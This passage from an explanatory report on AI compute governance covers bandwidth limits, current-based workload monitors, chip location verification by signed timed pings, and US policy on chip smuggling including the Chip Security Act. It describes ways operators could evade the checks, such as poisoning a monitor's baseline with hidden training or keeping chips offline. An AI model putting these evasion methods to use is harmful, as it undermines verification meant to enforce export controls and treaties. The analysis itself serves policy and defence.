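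They then tried DiLoCo, one of the low-communication methods described earlier, with 500 steps between exchanges. This reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but even 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send at one megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit remained effective against DiLoCo. However, their monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers, so a real verifier would need separate equipment to measure or restrict the traffic.

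The right bandwidth limit depends on how busy the chips are. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes 100 kilobytes per second for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s. It cites figures for Google of 480 trillion tokens a month and computing power equal to 3 million H100s. At two bytes per token, that would average only about 12 kilobytes per second per rack. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 modern GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, at full speed could need 1.4 megabytes per second. If low-communication training methods worked equally well for a model of that size, training would need only about nine times that bandwidth. Compressing the text would widen the gap between inference and training, since a token probably needs less than one bit.

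The operator would also need a way to load new models. At the proposed limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. The *Mechanisms* report suggests allowing fast transfers occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A pod could also exchange gradients then, but it would already have trained alone for about 28,000 steps. In an experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training alone for 500 steps already gave worse results than training alone for 125.

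*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* doubts that bandwidth limits will be useful for long, because distributed training is improving quickly. The *Mechanisms* report expects a gap to remain, but accepts that the limits may have to change. A bigger threat may be the growing share of computing used to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The chips that generate these answers mostly send text, so they could help build a new model without exceeding the limits.

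### What inspectors have to establish

These methods all depend on someone having checked the building. A tap misses data that leaves by another cable, a power meter misses a second electricity supply, and a bandwidth limit fails if the pods can communicate by radio. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three include re-running declared work.

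Inspectors would count the chips, follow the cables and look for undeclared equipment. Cameras would show whether anyone moved the chips or changed the wiring between visits. Governments could start doing this immediately, according to the *Mechanisms* report, although a rival state would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings. The report suggests that inspectors with access to secret code might have to live on site for a time, with limits on their contact with home.

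### Recognising permitted work by its electric current

Temporary access of that kind would also let inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The classifiers described earlier learn to recognise training, including any disguises their designers anticipated. The *Mechanisms* report instead proposed recording the permitted jobs and flagging anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the first known test of this approach with measurements made outside the chip.

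Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. A program learned the normal pattern of these three activities from data that included no training workloads, then scored each five-second stretch by how unusual it was. The stretches started one second apart, and the monitor raised an alarm when three out of five in a row scored above a threshold.

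The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 short periods of training among declared inference, and the program caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because less than half an hour of that time was inference and the rest was idling.

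The test used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. It also left out low-rank fine-tuning mixed with inference, the disguise that worked best against the earlier classifiers. It is therefore too early to say that this approach is better at catching a determined operator.

The monitor's main weakness is that it depends entirely on recordings of permitted work. Some omissions from the recordings are obvious because they cause false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But an omission can also go unnoticed. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the program and another to set the alarm threshold. When idling was missing only from the teaching set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no false alarms and missed all 188 periods of training.

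An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by training while the inspectors made their recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. A verifier can test the monitor by running some training openly. This test would have exposed the missing idle recordings, but not the added training, because the monitor still recognised undisguised training almost every time.

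Kimpson compares the recordings to the templates used in verifying nuclear warheads. Inspectors can compare a sealed object with a reference warhead, but they first have to be sure that the reference is a real warhead. Similarly, they have to be sure that the operator ran only permitted work during the recordings. Permitted AI work also keeps changing, which is mostly not a problem with warheads. A company may introduce new models every few months, and each new kind of work needs new recordings. Even with the same model, when the program had recordings from only one day, it flagged 29% of token generation on other days.

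An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. For example, it sounded almost continuously during scientific and other non-AI work. Kimpson therefore suggests treating alarms like anomalies in nuclear inspections, where inspectors ask questions before making accusations. Cankaya adds that both sides should agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheat could blame every alarm on faulty equipment, or an innocent fault could end the agreement.

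### On-chip and off-chip checks compared

| | On-chip checks | Off-chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Chips can already sign reports about their identity and software, but not about how much computing they have done | Re-running inference works in experiments, and taps and bandwidth limits exist as prototypes. Trusted clusters and the analysis of traffic inside a cluster still need research |
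| Intrusiveness | Little need for visits, but detailed checks require software that can read the customer's code or data | Inspectors and equipment on site. Re-running also requires the operator to store its data and bring samples to a trusted cluster |
| Dependence on the chip maker | High, because the maker controls the design, the firmware and usually the keys | Low for taps, sensors and bandwidth limits, but higher for re-running if it needs the same kind of chip |

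On-chip checks are more convenient for a cloud provider or a friendly government that already trusts the chip maker. Between rivals, off-chip checks have a large advantage because the verifier can add them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya aims for added equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and can be installed in weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet that target.

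On-chip checks could eventually be more precise than off-chip checks because they observe the calculations directly. Off-chip checks will probably always leave some computing unexplained. This matters little while training a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computing, but as developers learn to build equally capable models with less, the unexplained computing could be enough to train one. Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip checks to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

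## How can a chip's location be verified?

Network taps and power meters help only in buildings the verifier knows about, so someone first has to find the chips. This is the main problem for governments that restrict exports. An exported chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain because researchers infer it from the cases that came to light. For 2024 alone, the estimate in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) ranged from tens of thousands of chips to a million.

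### Seven ways to locate a chip

The most recent detailed comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares them on verifiability (someone other than the owner can check the result), accuracy (the result is precise enough to act on), security (the owner would find it hard to fake the result) and repeatability (the verifier can check the same chip again later).

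Only physical inspection and delay-based verification, which CSET calls "ping-based", met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The precision figures in the table come from *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Main weakness |
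|---|---|---|
| Owner's statement or inventory records | The owner's word | The owner can lie |
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | A position calculated from satellite signals, usually to within 3–100 metres | Walls block the signals, and the owner can fake them cheaply |
| Internet address or nearby radio transmitters | The networks around the chip, to within 50–500 metres in most cities if they include phone masts | The owner can manipulate the information |
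| Video inspection | A remote tour of the site | The owner can stage or fabricate the video |
| Mail-in inspection | Chips that the owner sends to an inspector | It shows that the owner can obtain the chip, not where the chip normally runs |
| Physical inspection | An inspector's visit | It is slow and expensive |
| Delay-based verification | The time a chip takes to return a signed reply, which locates it to within 10–1,000 kilometres | It is imprecise, and the chip must be running and connected |

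GPS is in theory the most precise of these methods, but it is poorly suited to data centres. IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200. In testimony to Congress, Feld (2026) described jamming and faking as common military techniques in the Ukrainian and Iranian conflicts. Receivers can authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which would make faking harder, but each data centre would need an antenna with a view of the sky.

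Video is cheaper than a visit, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that an owner could now generate the footage with AI. Physical inspection is much harder to fool, and inspectors need to examine only a random sample of the chips, as in the fingerprint checks described earlier. But someone has to travel to each site, and the inspection only shows where the chips were during the visit. Avellar therefore recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

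### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based verification uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a message very quickly, it must be close to the sender. An unsigned design paper that builds on IAPS's study, and is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how to turn this into a working system. In outline:

1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number and notes the time on its own clock.
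2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signed number back.
3. The server notes the time of arrival and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Network congestion can only lengthen a reply, so the shortest time is the most informative.
5. The server converts this time into a maximum distance.
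6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the verifier works out which area lies within all the maximum distances.
7. The verifier compares that area with the chip's intended location. If they do not match, the verifier repeats the test over hours or days before treating the mismatch as suspicious.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so:

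maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This limit holds even if the outward and return journeys took different times, because it depends only on the total distance.

Suppose an exporter sold a chip for use in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives a reply from the chip in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, since cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the route adds delays.

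The chip also needs time to sign the number. Each millisecond it spends signing adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance, unless the server subtracts that time. The server can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could have signed. If it subtracted 20 milliseconds and the chip had needed only 15, the maximum distance would be 500 kilometres too small.

Most accelerators can't exchange messages with a landmark server directly, so a CPU in the same machine has to relay them. The accelerator must still do the signing during the timed exchange. If the CPU could sign, the server would be measuring the distance to the CPU, and the accelerator might be somewhere else.

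### Why an operator can add delay but not remove it

Suppose a chip is in Shenzhen and its operator wants it to appear to be in Singapore. The operator could not prepare a reply in advance, because the random number is new each time. An accomplice's computer in Singapore could receive the number within a millisecond, but it could not sign it without the chip's key. It would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature to come back. Proxy servers and virtual private networks, which make internet traffic appear to come from another country, cannot remove this delay, because each extra stop lengthens the journey.

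The operator can easily delay the reply. A 20-millisecond delay would increase the maximum distance by 2,000 kilometres, but the larger circle would still contain the chip's true position. An operator can therefore make a chip's location uncertain, but cannot use a delay to falsely prove that a chip in Shenzhen is in Singapore.

This makes a fast reply much better evidence than a slow one. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or from a compliant one with a poor connection. The design paper notes that some internet providers send domestic traffic through other countries. A chip 50 kilometres from the server might then take 30 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it was within 3,000 kilometres. If the server were in Singapore, that would not rule out Shenzhen. AI Frontiers points out that a deliberately delayed reply would produce a suspiciously large range of possible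 locations, which might justify an investigation. Because a poor connection could have the same effect, it would not justify an accusation.

IAPS distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere in the world and showing that it is not in a forbidden country. The second is considerably easier, because an honest owner will usually want the chip to respond quickly. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald gave the example of a chip sold to Malaysia. A quick reply to a nearby server would show officials that the chip was not much further away, without revealing its exact location. CNAS (2025) likewise recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China.

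### What several servers add

A measurement from one landmark server limits the chip's location to a circle around that server, and a measurement from a second can rule out much of that circle. If two servers are 1,000 kilometres apart and the chip is within 600 kilometres of each, it must lie where the two circles overlap, an area about 660 kilometres long and 200 kilometres across at its widest. A third server in a different direction could shrink this area further.

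Extra servers also protect against a faulty or dishonest one. If an operator bribed the owner of a single server to report a time of 2 milliseconds, that time would conflict with the other servers' measurements. The design paper recommends a method that still works when a limited fraction of the servers are compromised.

Verifiers can get more precise results by having the landmark servers time signals to one another, which shows how fast traffic actually moves in a region. The design paper suggests drawing a curve that covers about 95% of these measurements and using it to convert delays into distances. This gives smaller areas than using the speed of light in fibre, but the distance limit is no longer absolute, because about 5% of the measurements fall outside the curve.

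Calibration also makes an unusually fast private connection somewhat useful to a smuggler. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region travels at half the speed of light in fibre. A verifier in Singapore would then take a 26-millisecond reply to mean that a chip was at most 1,300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen with an almost perfectly direct line to the verifier could reply in that time, even though it is about twice that far away.

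Even the limit for fibre is not quite absolute, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply could come from 1,500 kilometres away, and a signal would take about 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. This would not help a smuggler if the verifier required a reply within 2 milliseconds. According to the design paper, few smugglers are likely to attempt such attacks because they take specialised knowledge and a lot of money, but IAPS accepts that moderately and highly capable opponents could still manipulate the results.

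### How precise are the results?

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that delay-based verification has worked in demonstrations on NVIDIA H100s. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software also uses communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. These reports suggest that the chips can support this method. But its precision depends mostly on the network and the position of the servers, so a successful demonstration in one place is weak evidence of how well the method would work in another.

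Claims about precision vary. The design paper cites a 2022 study with a median error below 100 kilometres in Europe, using 80 landmark servers chosen from a network of 3,500 computers. Another study achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmark servers. IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on method and conditions.

A median error of 100 kilometres means that half the estimates were off by more than that. This is also the error of the best guess at a chip's position, and the area that a verifier can be sure contains the chip will usually be larger. The studies covered Europe and the United States, which have dense, fast networks. Results could be worse in places where smuggling is more of a concern.

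An error of 100 kilometres in a chip's estimated location could matter a great deal in Taiwan, though it hardly matters in Singapore, which is far from China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and light in fibre could cross it and return in 1.3 milliseconds. Small network delays could therefore hide the difference between a chip in Taiwan and one on the Chinese coast. The design paper recommends placing more servers near such borders and perhaps adding authenticated satellite positioning.

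### Four conditions for a working system

The method depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. If someone could copy the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer every challenge while the chip ran in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said in AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's documents describe a key on the chip itself, where it would be very difficult to remove. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) are less confident that a key could stay secret if the chip's owner physically attacked the chip, and propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead.

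The verifier also needs landmark servers near the chips and has to trust whoever runs them. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and a system aimed at a few smuggling routes would need fewer. The verifier could rent them from cloud providers but would have to choose the sites carefully, because a server with an indirect connection to the chip's internet provider would add delay to every measurement.

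Someone must also keep a register of where each chip is supposed to be, and update it as owners sell or move their chips. Without it, a verifier who locates a chip in Malaysia can't tell whether it belongs there. The register can also help the verifier notice changes. If a chip has always answered a server in 3 milliseconds and suddenly takes 15, its owner may have moved it, although a change in the network could have the same effect.

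The last condition is a rule for chips that do not reply, since the simplest way to evade a location check is to ignore it. A smuggler can keep a chip offline or block the messages with a firewall. But honest owners also switch chips off, store spares and keep some data centres offline for security. Avellar notes that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses, where they may spend some time before installation.

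Suppose a register lists a million exported chips. Smugglers have taken 1% of them, and none of those reply. In a given week, 3% of the others are silent for innocent reasons. The verifier would have about 40,000 silent chips to explain, and only about a quarter of them would be smuggled.

Looking at groups of chips would help detect smuggling, because honest owners' chips that don't reply to location checks should be scattered among many buyers, whereas a smuggler may divert a whole shipment. If one distributor sold 2,000 chips and none has ever replied, that is a strong reason to visit. Owners could also be required to report when they sell, store or retire a chip. For data centres that must stay offline, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits as an alternative.

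Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant in which neighbouring systems repeatedly confirm to one another that they are still together, so the regular checks need no distant servers. These checks could reveal that a few machines had been removed from a large site, but not where the site is or whether the entire group had been moved together. The method would therefore work best as a supplement to occasional checks of the group's location.

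### Costs and the case for a central system

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $30,000 each, about 33 H100s cost $1 million. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thought that NVIDIA would need only a firmware update and that the update would take little work.

CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, calculating how much delay-based verification and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would probably detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The ranking does not seem to depend on one favorable assumption, although it comes from a model and nobody has tested it in the field. That ranking makes sense because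 a landmark server can test another thousand chips at little extra cost, while inspectors would have to travel to them.

The IAPS figure seems too low for a complete enforcement system. Over three years, $1 million would pay for the rented servers and perhaps one or two staff, but not for the people needed to investigate thousands of chips that do not respond. Much of that work would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Avellar says the agency is short of money and depends on outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar does not expect even that to be enough.

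CSET recommends a centralised delay-based system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. A single organisation, which could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent body, would know where each chip was supposed to be and report when it was somewhere else, even if the chip had changed hands several times. If each new owner had to report its own chips, a smuggler could simply buy chips and not report them. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip maker having to report one of its best customers.

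CSET would first let companies use any method that met the four criteria, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. Avellar also favours combining methods, starting with delay-based checks and adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Both proposals rely on outside organisations that the government trusts, but as of July 2026 the United States had no scheme for accrediting export auditors.

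### Would it reduce smuggling?

IAPS and CSET agree that delay-based verification is the most promising remote method and could give investigators useful leads, but they differ on how much it is likely to achieve. In 2024, IAPS thought it was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, and expected it to dissuade most opponents from trying to disguise a chip's location. CSET concluded that location verification would improve enforcement, but that significant shortcomings, which policymakers have paid too little attention to, limit its net value.

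The effect of location checks on smuggling is hard to predict. In August 2025, before the CSET report, Feldgoise suggested in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that the checks could be an effective deterrent. In October 2026, he told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smugglers, but that nobody could know how many. Any improvement would be difficult to measure even after the system was in place, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move now.

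A fall in the number of chips reporting from the wrong country would be especially hard to interpret, because it might mean that smuggling had declined or that smugglers had learned to keep their chips offline. The number of chips missing from the system would be a better measure of smuggling, as long as inspectors checked enough of them to find out why they were missing.

Some opponents doubt that the method would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include NVIDIA, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. Foster is not a neutral witness, but the demonstrations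 on H100s and NVIDIA's use of delays in its own software support the basic claim that the method can work. They do not show that it can withstand organised smugglers.

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that smugglers could disable the checks or route them through proxies, that the system would attract hackers, and that honest companies would bear most of the cost. The objection about proxies does not apply to delay-based verification, because a proxy makes a reply slower. Smugglers could still disable the checks, so the rule for chips that don't reply is very important.

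His concern about hackers applies more to the register than to the timing of pings. A ping gives only a rough location, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about how the customer was using the chip. A register listing the owner and site of every advanced chip would be much more valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. The organisation that kept it would need good security, and might store only the country or region where each chip should be.

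### What a verified location leaves open

Hoefer's strongest argument is that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it and for what. In his example, a GPU in Singapore could be providing cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Two chips used in these different ways could be in neighbouring racks and give identical results in every location check.

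A location check would also miss a customer in Shenzhen who rented a chip in Singapore over the internet, and the design paper states that its system cannot handle such remote use. The system cannot detect computing on chips made in China either, because they would not be part of it.

Avellar therefore treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. To check the user, an exporter can search corporate records for hidden owners and links to restricted companies before it sells the chips, but this does not reveal who rents them a year later. To check the use, the exporter can compare what a customer says it will do with its known line of business. A property company that ordered 5,000 accelerators for "internal research" would warrant further questions. An established cloud company would not stand out in the same way, because its business is renting chips to others.

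Knowing where chips are and who uses them may not reveal what they are used for. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models to spread. Such a data centre could have a permitted owner, customer and location. A location check is enough if the export controls are meant to keep the hardware out of China, but if they are meant to limit the computing available to Chinese developers or the use of their models, a verifier would need the cloud provider's records and some evidence of the workload.

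IAPS suggested that location data might also reveal large clusters and give a rough idea of the size of a model in training. This seems optimistic, because 10,000 chips that report from within 100 kilometres of one another could be in a single building or in several data centres with different owners. Only the cluster's network and billing records would show whether they were working on the same job. Location data would still give a useful upper limit on the computing available in a region, provided that most of its chips were on the register and replied.

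Verifying an agreement between rival states would require more precise locations than enforcing export controls does. An exporter only needs to know that a chip has not left a permitted country, and it can put servers nearby. Under a treaty, the verifier might need to know that chips inside China were still at declared sites. According to the design paper, China's internet filtering and network layout would probably make readings there less precise. Better servers would not fully solve this, because even an error of ten kilometres could hide a move from a declared data centre to a secret one across the same city. A delay-based check could show that the chips were still in the area, but inspectors would have to confirm that they were in the right building.

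## Which checks are in use or required by law?

By early December 2026, a new US export rule took into account who was using a chip over the internet. NVIDIA was about to make some foreign cloud companies report where their chips were, and Congress was considering a bill that would require checks on exported AI chips. The main reason for all three was fear that China was getting computing power that export controls were meant to deny it.

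### How much smuggling is there?

The estimates given earlier vary widely. At $30,000 each, the 450,000 chips in Tavenner's estimate for 2024 and 2025 would be worth about $13.5 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

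Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but only about the smuggling that investigators have found. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, for allegedly diverting processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the indictment to new urgency in Congress. On 25 March, the Justice Department announced a case accusing two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted NVIDIA chips worth $170 million. These figures come from an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, more than nine times the price of an H100, so the 600 items were probably whole servers with several GPUs each.

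The same article describes defendants who allegedly used dummy servers and switched labels to hide what they were doing. An inspector who only counted servers might not notice, but a dummy server could not pass a delay-based check because it could not sign the reply.

A US investigation of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, could involve much larger amounts. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) mentions documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. That is close to the value of all the chips in Tavenner's estimate, but it does not show how many chips, if any, reached China.

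In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Unlike a delay-based check, a tracker can work while a chip is in a lorry or a warehouse. But the tracker is separate from the chip, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind. Trackers are therefore more useful for investigating particular suspects than for checking every exported chip.

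### What Fleet Intelligence does

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free software service, in December 2025. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists three uses that NVIDIA has advertised: customers can see all their GPUs worldwide in one place, monitor the health of the machines, and verify cryptographically that the GPUs are intact. The first two uses depend on telemetry, and the third is a form of attestation. The software is open source, so customers can read the code before they install it.

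The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays, according to EconoTimes. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Newsroom America describes this exchange in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

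NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service was at first optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will use it to show the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg described the new measures as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Political pressure probably played a part, since the announcement came the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

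Some sellers may welcome the requirement. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would use the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs.

The tool still covers few GPUs, just over 100,000. That is about 2.5% of the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs, before counting any newer chips, and less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The new requirement should increase coverage, but NVIDIA has not said how many GPUs foreign neoclouds own or what share of the 100,000 is outside the United States.

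The announcement also omits details that determine how much the tool can prove: a starting date, the precision of the location estimates, whether the GPU itself must sign the timed reply, and what will happen to a provider whose chips stop reporting.

A foreign neocloud has good reason to comply, because it has a business to protect and probably wants to buy more chips. A shell company that buys servers once and sends them to China lacks that incentive, and may never describe itself as a cloud provider. Fleet Intelligence is therefore likely to be better at confirming that known customers still have their chips than at finding chips that have already disappeared.

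### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would extend checks to exported data-centre AI chips from every designer, not just NVIDIA. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The details below come from that proposal, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and negotiators may have changed some of them since.

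The June text covers advanced AI chips and computers containing them if they already fall under US export controls. It applies when someone exports them or transfers them to a new owner or location abroad. It excludes chips in the United States, CPUs, network switches, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming GPUs would therefore be exempt, even if the buyer used them for AI training.

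Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. These countries include every country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The term "mechanism" is misleading because two of the four permitted methods need no technology on the chip.

| Permitted method | What it would show | Main limitation |
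|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | The chips were at the approved site during the visit | The text does not require visits to be random or unannounced |
| Periodic statements from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation | That organisation can account for all its chips | Commerce must trust its records and its control of the site |
| Delay-based verification with a trusted landmark server | The chip is within a certain distance of the server | The chip must be switched on and connected |
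| Another method, or a combination, that Commerce finds convincing | Depends on the method | Much depends on Commerce's judgement |

The second method would suit an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia. To qualify, the company would have to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company, so it could accept such statements from a large American company but require timed replies from a new reseller.

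Huizenga's text would let Commerce decide whether its final rule should require companies to report every failed check, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The requirement could also cover signs of tampering. Commerce could also choose to keep a register of each chip's location and current user. These two choices could matter more than the choice of method, because delay-based verification needs both a register and a rule for chips that do not respond.

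The Act would not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" (which disables a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or physical changes to the hardware for location verification. Companies that only manufacture chips designed by others would have no duties under it. Commerce could waive any requirement that put too heavy a burden on American competitiveness, but only after consulting other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative justification.

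These limits rule out most of the ambitious designs described earlier, including compute meters and operating licences, at least at first. Within two years of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to study possible improvements, including how much it would cost an owner to defeat each method on a large scale. The study would be useful because there is little public evidence on that cost. The department could then take up to two more years to require anything stronger.

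In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects to the bill's long deadlines and its use of the word "periodic". An owner who knows the date of an audit could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. This is a fair criticism of the bill's text, but Commerce could require random visits in its detailed rules. The deadlines are harder to fix without the department's cooperation. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress on possible methods and until the end of 2027 to issue the final rule, though it could act sooner.

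The wording has also weakened. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June version requires it only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. If Commerce did not want strict checks, it would have considerable freedom to recommend mild ones.

The defence bill was not yet law on 8 December 2026, when a senior House Republican released its text. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days, and that the chip measures gained momentum after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which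 China denies. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The ban would probably keep smuggling profitable, which would make the tracking requirements more important.

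### The dispute over feasibility

When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, they said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association contradicted this in its March 2026 objection, but Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill who sits on the House science committee, has given an account of private talks with NVIDIA that supports it. According to Newsroom America, he recalled that the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

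Both accounts could be partly right. The association represents many companies, and a smaller chip designer may not have NVIDIA's software or staff. But it is hard to call the whole bill "infeasible", because a company could comply through audits. The objection is strongest if Commerce requires timed replies from every exported chip, including chips in offline data centres or in countries with poor networks.

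NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November further weakens the objection, because a company is unlikely to require customers to use a tool that does not work at all. But neither the announcement nor Foster's account shows that tracking would catch dishonest customers.

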